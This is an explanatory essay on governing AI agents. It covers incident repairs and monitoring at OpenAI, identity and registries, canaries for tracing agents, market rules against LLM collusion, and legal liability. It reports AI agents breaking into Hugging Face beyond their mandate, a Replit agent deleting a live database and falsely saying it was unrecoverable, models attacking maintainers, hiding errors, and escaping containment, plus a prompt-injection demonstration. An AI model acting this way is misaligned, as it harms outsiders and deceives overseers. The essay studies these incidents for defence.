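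The main limitation is that METR's remit excluded training, safeguards, and OpenAI's response and planned repairs. METR's evidence strongly supports the account of what the agents did and the role of the impossible tasks. For the other three causes, the public has to rely on OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would prefer investigations by outside researchers who can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs would work. These might take weeks or months.

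One reader who commented on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted such investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's transport accident investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more data, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

A different criticism is that OpenAI drew the wrong lesson. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", and objects that its report contains almost none of the models' reasoning. The objection about missing reasoning is fair for the technical report, but OpenAI's shorter account quotes a good deal of it. Whether the first criticism is fair depends on the repairs. Better isolation and faster alerts are ordinary engineering, but if an agent recognises an attack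 as unauthorised and continues anyway, isolation can only contain the problem.

### The repairs and how far anyone has tested them

| Repair | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for stopping safely | Training and impossible tasks | No results in the August reports |
| Stricter isolation | Missing safeguards | OpenAI's models attacked it and found weaknesses |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Missing safeguards | It would have detected the July activity in time |
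| 30-minute rule and central halting | Poor escalation | No published trial in a real emergency |
| Pauses | Restarting too soon | OpenAI has used them at least twice |
| Safety cases | Restarting too soon | Still partly an aspiration |

OpenAI is expanding training that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Suppose solving a task earns one point and stopping earns 0.2. An agent with a 5% chance of cheating successfully would then score higher on average by stopping, but so would an agent with a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly. OpenAI could avoid this by rewarding agents for stopping only when a task is impossible, but it may not know which of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible.

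There is better evidence for monitoring. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied, in which the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. An earlier alert had also worked two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the run continue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

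In June, staff needed a reason to stop the run, but under the 30-minute rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The events of 19 July suggest that this would help. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets and took control of the cluster. Provided the alert counted as one of the most severe, the rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, before either happened.

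Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's keys for others to use only 26 minutes after the first leak from its servers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system does not reduce the time someone takes to give that order. OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically when staff do not respond.

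The online retailer could adopt a similar rule. Pausing the refund agent for half an hour would delay about 42 claims, while leaving a serious fault running could cost up to $7,000 an hour. Most of the retailer's alarms are false, so the rule should apply only to serious ones, such as a payment to the wrong person or a change to the agent's own limits.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training runs remained on hold in August while smaller ones continued. The first repairs did not fully hold, and OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new containment,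 and that they found several weaknesses, including ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. This is the most convincing test of any of the repairs because the attackers resemble the agents that the containment has to hold. It shows that OpenAI can find such weaknesses, though others may remain.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report problems. In *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, Kanchwala describes models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. More disclosures may reflect better reporting rather than worse behaviour by the models.

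OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star", though the company wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues. On 7 July, such a document would have had to explain why the agents could not communicate. Some staff already knew the agents could, so the document would have helped only if its writers had asked those staff or received their findings.

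### Two incidents with a single agent

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident while measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reports that no harm resulted. The circumstances resemble those of OpenAI's incident, but this model targeted an outsider without needing hundreds of other agents, so keeping agents apart is only a partial remedy.

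In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the Institute replayed the scenario and changed one condition at a time. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The model therefore probably did not attack simply because it took the target for part of a simulation. The result also suggests that adding a warning to the instructions would be a weak repair. Investigators can run such replays only if they keep the model and the original set-up.

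In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that the data could not be restored, which he soon discovered was wrong. When asked to explain itself, it wrote that it had "panicked". An investigator should not treat such an explanation as evidence of the cause, because it is more generated text.

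An investigator using CAST would ask why a ban on changes existed only in the agent's instructions, and why an agent doing development work could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Anyone can test this repair by telling the agent to delete the live database and seeing whether it can. OpenAI has no equally simple way to check whether a model has learnt to stop.

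### What surveys can show about frequency

Three incidents are too few to show how often agents go wrong. Surveys of companies give figures, but firms that sell protection against such incidents commission many of these surveys. SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, had Dimensional Research survey 353 IT professionals in 2025. Eighty per cent said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents, reported in 2026 that 88% of organisations in its survey had confirmed or suspected a security incident involving agents in the past year.

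These figures suggest that problems are not confined to AI laboratories, but they are a poor guide to the share of agents' actions that are unintended. Suppose 80% of companies have at least one unintended action in a year, and such actions occur independently. The average is then about 1.6 per company. If each company has 20 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, about one action in 4.5 million is unintended. If each company has a single agent that takes ten actions a day, about one in 2,300 is. The survey result would be the same in both cases, although the second rate is about 2,000 times higher.

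The answers also depend on what companies notice and how they define an incident. An "unintended action" may be anything from opening the wrong file to revealing a password, and a company with good logs will find more of them. On 18 July 2026, an OpenAI executive could have said in good faith that the company's agents had never attacked another firm. Asking the same companies the same questions again would give better evidence of a trend. To measure its own failure rate, the retailer should count confirmed failures per thousand claims and record suspected ones separately.

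## Governing agents that deal with other organisations' agents

The retailer can count its own agents' failures because it holds their logs, and it can switch those agents off. When its stock agent buys kettles from a supplier's agent, some of the evidence of any failure is on the supplier's computers, and the retailer can correct only its own side of the system.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under rules that all the participants have accepted, either by agreement among themselves or as a platform's terms. Each organisation relies on those rules and on whoever enforces them. An open environment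 has no common authority, so an organisation has to verify a stranger's agent for itself or deal with it without trust.

The retailer's three agents started under singular governance. If the stock agent joins a trading platform where suppliers' agents have signed up to the same terms, it moves to federated governance. If it then searches the web for cheaper kettles and negotiates with any agent that replies, it is in an open environment. The agent may be no more capable than before, because the tier depends on where the retailer uses it.

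An organisation can also move into a different tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers may already be dealing with customers' agents. The retailer's refund agent answers anyone who writes in, so software probably submits some of the claims without the retailer knowing. A supplier's agent might also ask the stock agent to continue a negotiation in an outside chat app, where the platform's rules no longer apply. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar risk by using hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw assistant accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. The retailer can prevent such moves by letting the stock agent connect only to services on an approved list.

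### How four practices weaken

Reid and colleagues examine four practices at each tier. Attribution identifies the agent that caused an outcome and the principal behind it. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and intervene, and evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
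|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution** | The retailer joins up its own logs | Each company holds part of the record | An agent may have no traceable owner |
| **Authorisation** | The retailer can withdraw a permission at once | Withdrawing a permission does not undo a deal | The retailer may be unable to check a seller's mandate |
| **Oversight** | The retailer can watch every agent | Only the platform can watch all of them | Nobody can watch all of them |
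| **Evaluation** | The retailer tests its agents together | Companies have to test jointly | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |

Suppose the stock agent orders "90" on the platform, meaning 90 kettles, but the supplier's agent reads it as 90 cartons of six, and the supplier ships 540 kettles. Both logs are accurate, and a form with a quantity field would have helped only if it also fixed the unit. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary and a step in which both agents restate the terms before either commits. For disputes, they suggest a common log in which each company marks its own entries with a cryptographic signature that others can check but not forge. A signature proves that the supplier stood by its record at the time, but not that the record is correct.

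Authorisation can fail even when both sides agree on the terms. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel an order placed within one company, but this seller may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed to the deal would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have reduced its cost.

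Oversight and evaluation are harder because no participant can see or test the others' agents. The retailer could build imitation suppliers and test against those, but the results would depend on its guesses about how real suppliers' agents behave. Joint trials on a shared test platform provide better evidence. In an open environment, even good evidence becomes outdated, because an agent that passed its tests among a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. Another organisation's agent may also hide an ability during a test and use it afterwards.

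The retailer still has two options there. It can narrow the agent's job, for example by letting it collect quotes from unknown sellers but not buy from them. Or it can give the agent more freedom and join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and conduct, an approach that Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance because it has many centres of authority. The first option is the better place to start because it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

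### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to understand and answer for each contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he could not tell who was running the agent. Someone claiming to be its operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack him.

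Matplotlib's safeguards kept the unwanted code out. But Shambaugh had no way to reach the person who could stop the agent, and readers of the post could not tell whether a person had ordered it. If the operator's account is true, the owner may also have learnt of the attack only after it was public.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such agents are hard to trace. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The company that hosts the model has logs for every account but does not know which session caused the harm. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The two companies found the connection only when their separate investigations met.

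Their solution is a "canary", a distinctive signal that links the two sets of evidence:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a unique code where the agent will read it. It might add the reference RMA-7T4Q19 to a support message.
2. The agent's harness includes the message in its next prompt, which goes to the company hosting the model.
3. The authorised body gives that company the code and a narrow period in which to look for it.
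4. The company searches its logs and finds the account that sent the prompt.

A dishonest owner could strip out strange codes or have another program paraphrase everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues counter this with a combination of features, such as the subject and tone of a phone call, that an owner cannot remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task. In their trials, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when nobody tried to hide, and the combined features survived attempts to disguise them.

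In the matplotlib case, a reply containing a code might have led to an account if a model company had agreed to search for the code. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, and an account opened with false details may not identify the owner. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases, but argue that it is too slow for the number of incidents agents could cause.

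### Identifiers and certificates

Governing agents that deal with other organisations' agents would be easier if agents carried identification from the start. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need more than good training, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for systems outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. Three parts of this infrastructure concern identity.

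Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links an agent to them. A certificate records a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent identifier marks a single running copy of an agent, and can include the agent's certificates and its link to the person or company.

Suppose a supplier's agent offers the retailer 90 kettles for $1,800. It presents an identifier, a certificate that lets it sell goods worth up to $5,000, and a link to the supplier. Before the stock agent replies, ordinary software at the retailer checks that the signatures come from issuers the retailer trusts, and that the certificate is still valid and belongs to this agent. If a check fails, the software can refuse the deal or pass it to a buyer. A language model should not make these checks, because a persuasive message might lead it to skip them.

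Existing tools do only part of this. An access token identifies an agent to one service but cannot connect its activity across several, and an internet address may not identify a single user because many can share it. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, note that agents now advertise their abilities in informal, unverified descriptions. They regard the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, as useful for connecting systems but not enough to govern them.

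A certificate is also only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A certificate can go out of date as an agent's memory grows.

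According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Websites once had a similar problem, which the free certificate service Let's Encrypt largely solved. Nobody has the funding or standing to do the same for agents. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central body that everyone consults. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work poorly for agents that run for months.

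Progress is faster where a company already runs the network. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and the banks can each tell that an agent made the purchase. This is federated governance, but it covers only payments on Mastercard's network.

### Registries and reputation

A retailer can use an identifier to check who a seller is, but not whether the seller delivers. A registry could list agents along with reports from those who have dealt with them. The registry's main weakness is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many different parties.

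Suppose 20 real buyers have rated a kettle seller and 12 were satisfied, a score of 60%. The seller then registers 80 more agents, each of which leaves a glowing report, and the score rises to 92%. If the registry knows that one company owns all 80 agents and counts each company once, the score is 13 out of 21, or 62%. The registry should also discard the seller's report on itself. Reputation therefore depends on identity binding, and a registry that accepts anonymous reports may be worse than no registry, because it makes an unreliable seller look safe.

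The danger is realistic. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million registered agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Honest agents may also distort scores. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that language models give too much weight to praise when they pass on gossip about one another, so a registry would have to encourage negative reports.

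Even if a seller's record is accurate, the seller may still cheat on a larger order. It might deliver ten orders of $500 on time and then disappear with a $20,000 advance. The retailer can limit what it has at stake, for instance to $1,000 with any seller it cannot identify. It also needs a limit for all such sellers together, say $5,000, because twenty of them might be the same company.

Chan and colleagues describe other tools that reduce the need for trust. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. A smart contract is a program that similarly releases money when a condition is met, but it needs a reliable source of facts. A courier's scan can confirm that a parcel arrived but not that it contains 90 working kettles. Rollback systems can reverse some actions after a mistake, although users may watch their agents less carefully if somebody else bears the cost of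 undoing the damage. Chan and colleagues suggest countering this with insurance terms, such as requiring the user to pay part of each loss.

### Markets designed for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. If so, evaluating agents one by one could miss the most capable system. They propose "sandbox economies", closed or partly closed markets in which agents trade under rules, with audits, reputation systems and oversight.

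*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these markets by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily their effects can spread to the human economy. A fully closed market is useful for experiments, and companies could use one for joint tests. A retailer that wants kettles needs a market that is at least partly open, because real goods and money eventually have to change hands.

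Prepaid balances can limit how much money companies lose when their agents trade with each other. Suppose 200 companies' agents trade on a platform from balances of $10,000 each, which employees can top up once a day. Even if every trade went wrong, the companies could lose at most $2 million before anyone had to decide whether to add more. The limit would not prevent other kinds of loss, such as empty shelves at a retailer that relied on the platform for its Christmas stock.

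*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that the world is drifting towards an accidental, open market because reversing course requires many parties to act together. If the retailer accepts a day's delay on each top-up, for example, it may lose the best stock to a competitor whose agent trades directly from a bank account. A platform could impose the delay on all its members, but they could leave for a platform without one.

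The case for designed markets is still mostly theoretical. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has tried the proposed decentralised forms of governance at scale. However, experimenters have tested one component, a public system of rules and penalties.

### Governance graphs and the Cournot experiment

Telling pricing agents not to collude may have little effect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches consequences to collusion through a published "governance graph", a file that both people and software can read. The file lists each standing a company can have in the market, the evidence that changes it, the penalties, and how a company can regain its standing.

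In the graph, a company starts as active and can be warned, fined and finally suspended. A program called the Oracle compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when they suggest collusion. A second program, the Controller, applies only the penalties the graph allows and records each one in a log that nobody can rewrite. Neither program changes what the agents decide to produce.

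The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which companies choose how much to make and the total determines the price. Two companies, each run by a language model, could both make two products. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of each product was

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2,

where *Q* is the total quantity. Each company could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each had the advantage in a different product.

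If the two companies compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each company earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, customers get fewer units, and each company earns $1,800. The arrangement is fragile, since either company could earn another $200 by entering the other's half of the market, at least until the other responded.

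Dividing the market gains each company about $356 a round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty will deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of the penalty and Δ*π* is the gain from colluding. Their lowest fine is 35% of a round's profit, or $630 on $1,800. With these figures, it would have to fall in more than 56% of rounds to make collusion unprofitable. Repeated violations raise the fine to 75%, which needs to fall in only about 26% of rounds. A slow regulator needs larger fines, because the companies keep their gains from the rounds before the first penalty.

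Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without rules, one where each agent's prompt banned collusion, and one with the governance graph. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far each company specialised in one product and dominated it, compared with normal competition.

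| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average level of collusion** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Runs at level 3 or 4** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs at level 4, severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban did not reliably reduce it, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. This is good evidence that penalties can reduce collusion when written instructions don't, at least in a market this simple.

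The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the result does not show that the agents stopped trying. The Oracle also checked for the same signs of specialisation and dominance that the researchers used to grade the result. Agents might have learnt to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in another way, so a separate measure of what customers paid would have been a stronger test. Because the agents under the graph received a notice about their standing in every round, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

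The market also had advantages that a real one may lack. All quantities were public, the Controller could take fines directly from profits, and no company could leave and return under another name. A trading platform could provide most of these conditions for its members, so governance graphs suit federated governance, but in an open environment nobody has the power to collect fines.

### The Flash Crash and circuit breakers

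Penalties act on companies one at a time, but a market can also fail because many programs respond to each other too quickly. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value and largely recovered within about half an hour.

According to the official account by the two American market regulators, one investor's selling program played an important role. The program was set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's rate would rise from 900 to 4,500, even if no new buyers had arrived. Like the retailer's stock agent, which treated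 refunds as weak demand, the program relied on a measure that no longer meant what its designers assumed.

A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced it with limits on how far a price can move. They also tightened the rules for the whole market, which now pauses for fifteen minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule paused trading four times in March 2020.

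Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once. The supplier raises its price to cope, the agents all leave, and the next supplier has the same problem. A platform could delay each switch by a day, or pause switching when too many customers switch at once. The delay would cost each household a little but give suppliers time to respond.

The comparison with stock exchanges fails partly because an exchange can stop the trades that pass through it, while agents paused on one platform can carry on by email or on another platform. Even linked financial markets have this problem. On one day in August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses left some funds halted while the shares they held were still trading, which made the funds harder to price.

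Exchanges also have prices, which give a clear signal of trouble, and can cancel some trades afterwards. The regulators' staff could demand records from brokers who knew their customers, but still took almost five months to publish their account. Among agents, the problem may instead be a false report that passes from one to the next, with no price to reveal it and no trade to cancel. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection for the interruption.

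The proposals also conflict on whether thresholds should be public. In a governance graph they are public, so that everyone can check the penalties. But Reid and colleagues advise hiding the triggers of circuit breakers that protect shared resources, so that agents cannot stay just below them. A platform could publish its rules and penalties but keep the exact triggers secret, and have an outside auditor confirm that it applies them fairly.

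The retailer can install its own circuit breaker without waiting for any of this. The breaker could stop the stock agent from placing more outside orders if prices rise 20% in an hour or if orders reach three times their usual value. This would keep the retailer from adding to the trouble, though it would not calm the market.

### Privacy, gatekeepers and agents that stay outside

Identifying agents means collecting information about the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could use identifiers to pick out valuable targets. They suggest that an intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only to those with a legal right to it. The identifier might show everyone else only that a real person is responsible.

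That would have met Shambaugh's most urgent need, which was to reach someone who could stop the agent. An intermediary could have forwarded his message without revealing a name, but its records would attract hackers and governments. Canaries carry a similar risk, because an official could plant a code in an article on a banned news site and ask model companies whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would allow only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, and would have companies limit and record them. These safeguards protect people only where the authorities respect the law.

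Whoever runs the main registry would also gain power over everyone who needs a listing. If a supplier were removed by mistake, other companies' agents might refuse to deal with it. An agent developer that owned a registry could refuse to recognise competitors' identifiers. Restaurants face a similar problem today because they cannot move their Yelp reviews to Google. Chan and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has pushed large messaging services to work with others, as a possible model.

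Competition between registries would reduce this power but might encourage lenient registries, as the TRUSTe case suggests. The retailer could accept several issuers and drop any whose certified suppliers often fail to deliver. An appeal process and records that a supplier can take to another registry would also help. Settling these matters early is important because a common standard is hard to replace. The internet's routing system, for example, does not check whether a network is entitled to the routes it announces, so in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version of the system has spread only slowly.

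The hardest objection to answer is that owners of the worst agents will not register them. Nobody can compel the owner of a privately run model to obtain an identifier, and an agent may pass as a person because tests to tell people from software are increasingly unreliable. Registration can still be worthwhile if registered agents get better service. Web browsers, for example, warn users about sites without a secure connection, and most sites now have one. The retailer could likewise pay identified suppliers in advance and unidentified ones only after delivery.

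Such limits should apply to anyone without identification, whether a person or software, because the retailer cannot reliably tell which it is dealing with. Some honest people will then wait longer for a refund or payment, so the retailer should give them another way to prove who they are. Even strict limits protect only the organisation that sets them. Matplotlib could refuse all code from unidentified agents, but that would not stop an agent from publishing an attack on a maintainer elsewhere. Only the company hosting the attack could take it down, or require a contact for the owner before letting an agent publish.

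## Assigning legal responsibility and reporting incidents

Even when an agent can be traced to its owner, the owner may not have to pay for the harm it did. An injured person who has no contract with the owner would usually sue for negligence. They would have to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Foreseeability is hard to show for emergent behaviour, because even an expert who examined every component might not have predicted it.

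Courts do not normally require people to foresee every detail of how harm will happen. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords still allowed his claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

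Foreseeability therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. Any company with a payment agent can foresee that the agent might pay the wrong person, but before 2026 few people would have foreseen that hundreds of agents might organise an attack through a server meant for installing software. Each published incident makes similar ones easier to foresee, so a company may be unable to rely on a defence that worked for an earlier one.

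### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the problem goes beyond a lack of evidence. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. If a machine keeps learning in use, its manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and its operator cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

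One reply is that using an unpredictable machine is a choice. The retailer may not know which refunds will be wrong, but it can estimate how many will be. It also decides how many claims the agent handles and whether customers can appeal. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard adds that there are several ways to hold someone responsible, and that some, such as demanding an explanation or a change in conduct, remain possible when full blame is not appropriate.

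*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap is real but consists of four problems. In a given case, it may be that nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain the decision, officials cannot account for it to the public, or engineers do not see preventing the harm as their job. This division is helpful because the law can handle compensation separately from blame. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for some failures, but the victim can still receive money, just as the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage however good the cage was.

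Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention centred on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

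Another example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. Elish's argument requires only that operators receive more blame than their control justifies, so it can hold even when the operator is partly at fault.

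An employee who approves a bad refund rarely has to pay for it, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. The employee may still lose their job. If the retailer allows ten seconds for a review that needs three minutes, it should treat a missed fraud as a fault in its staffing.

### Liability rules and their incentives

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* compares using an AI agent with hiring a human one, such as a broker. In both cases the agent may have information its principal lacks, use its discretion badly, or delegate work to others. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts these will work well enough on AI agents and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. The analysis identifies problems well but does not by itself determine who should pay when the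 principal and the agent's developer are different companies.

Vicarious liability would make the deployer liable for an agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's, even if the deployer was careful. However, the doctrine normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and an agent has no legal duties and perhaps no intentions. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes using objective standards of conduct, so that a court need not ask what a program intended. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal used existing law to decide a case in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to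 pay about C$812.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Its main advantage, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is that it affects how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose the refund agent saves the retailer $2,000 a day in wages but costs honest customers $2,500 a day, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the careful retailer pays nothing and keeps the agent, although the agent does $500 more harm than good each day. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to pay the $2,500, so it would stop using the agent.

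Under strict liability, companies may also abandon useful agents if they have to pay for harms that are mostly other people's fault. Strict liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from a $100 million accident than from a $1 million one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still had the money, but courts would have to estimate how bad the accident could have been.

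Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of compensation and might encourage safer practices, since insurers can charge more for risky agents. Correlated failures make such insurance difficult to provide. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer would pay out an average of $10 million a year, and rarely more than $20 million if the losses are independent. If all the companies use one model and fail together one year in a hundred, the average is the same, but the insurer would have to pay $1 billion in the bad year. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI-related claims.

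Another approach is to make each company in the supply chain responsible for what it controls. The developer tests the model, the supplier of a component states its limits, and the deployer sets permissions and trains reviewers. Each company can perform its task, but neither of the two relevant tasks covered the timeout between the retailer's refund and fraud agents. One company therefore also needs to be responsible for the combined system, and the deployer is usually the best candidate because it chose the combination.

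To prevent some wrongs before liability arises, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them. It also argues that the law should impose duties on agents without giving them rights. The paper warns of "AI henchmen" that would loyally commit crimes for their owners. An agent trained this way to follow the law might have refused to break into Hugging Face, because that was plainly unauthorised access. The training would not have prevented the retailer's empty shelves, because no single step was illegal. Laws can also be vague or unjust, and an agent that misreads them could refuse legitimate work.

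### When every party followed its own rules

Suppose the retailer bought its fraud agent from an outside supplier, which kept its promise to answer 99% of claims within ten seconds. The timeouts still emptied the shelves, even though the developer's model followed its instructions and the retailer relied on the supplier's promise.

The retailer would probably bear this loss itself. The supplier kept its promise, so there is no breach of contract, and negligence law in many countries offers little compensation for purely financial losses. This result is reasonable because the retailer could have fixed the problem most cheaply by refusing to treat silence as clearance. In its next contract, it could require the supplier to return "pending" whenever a check is unfinished.

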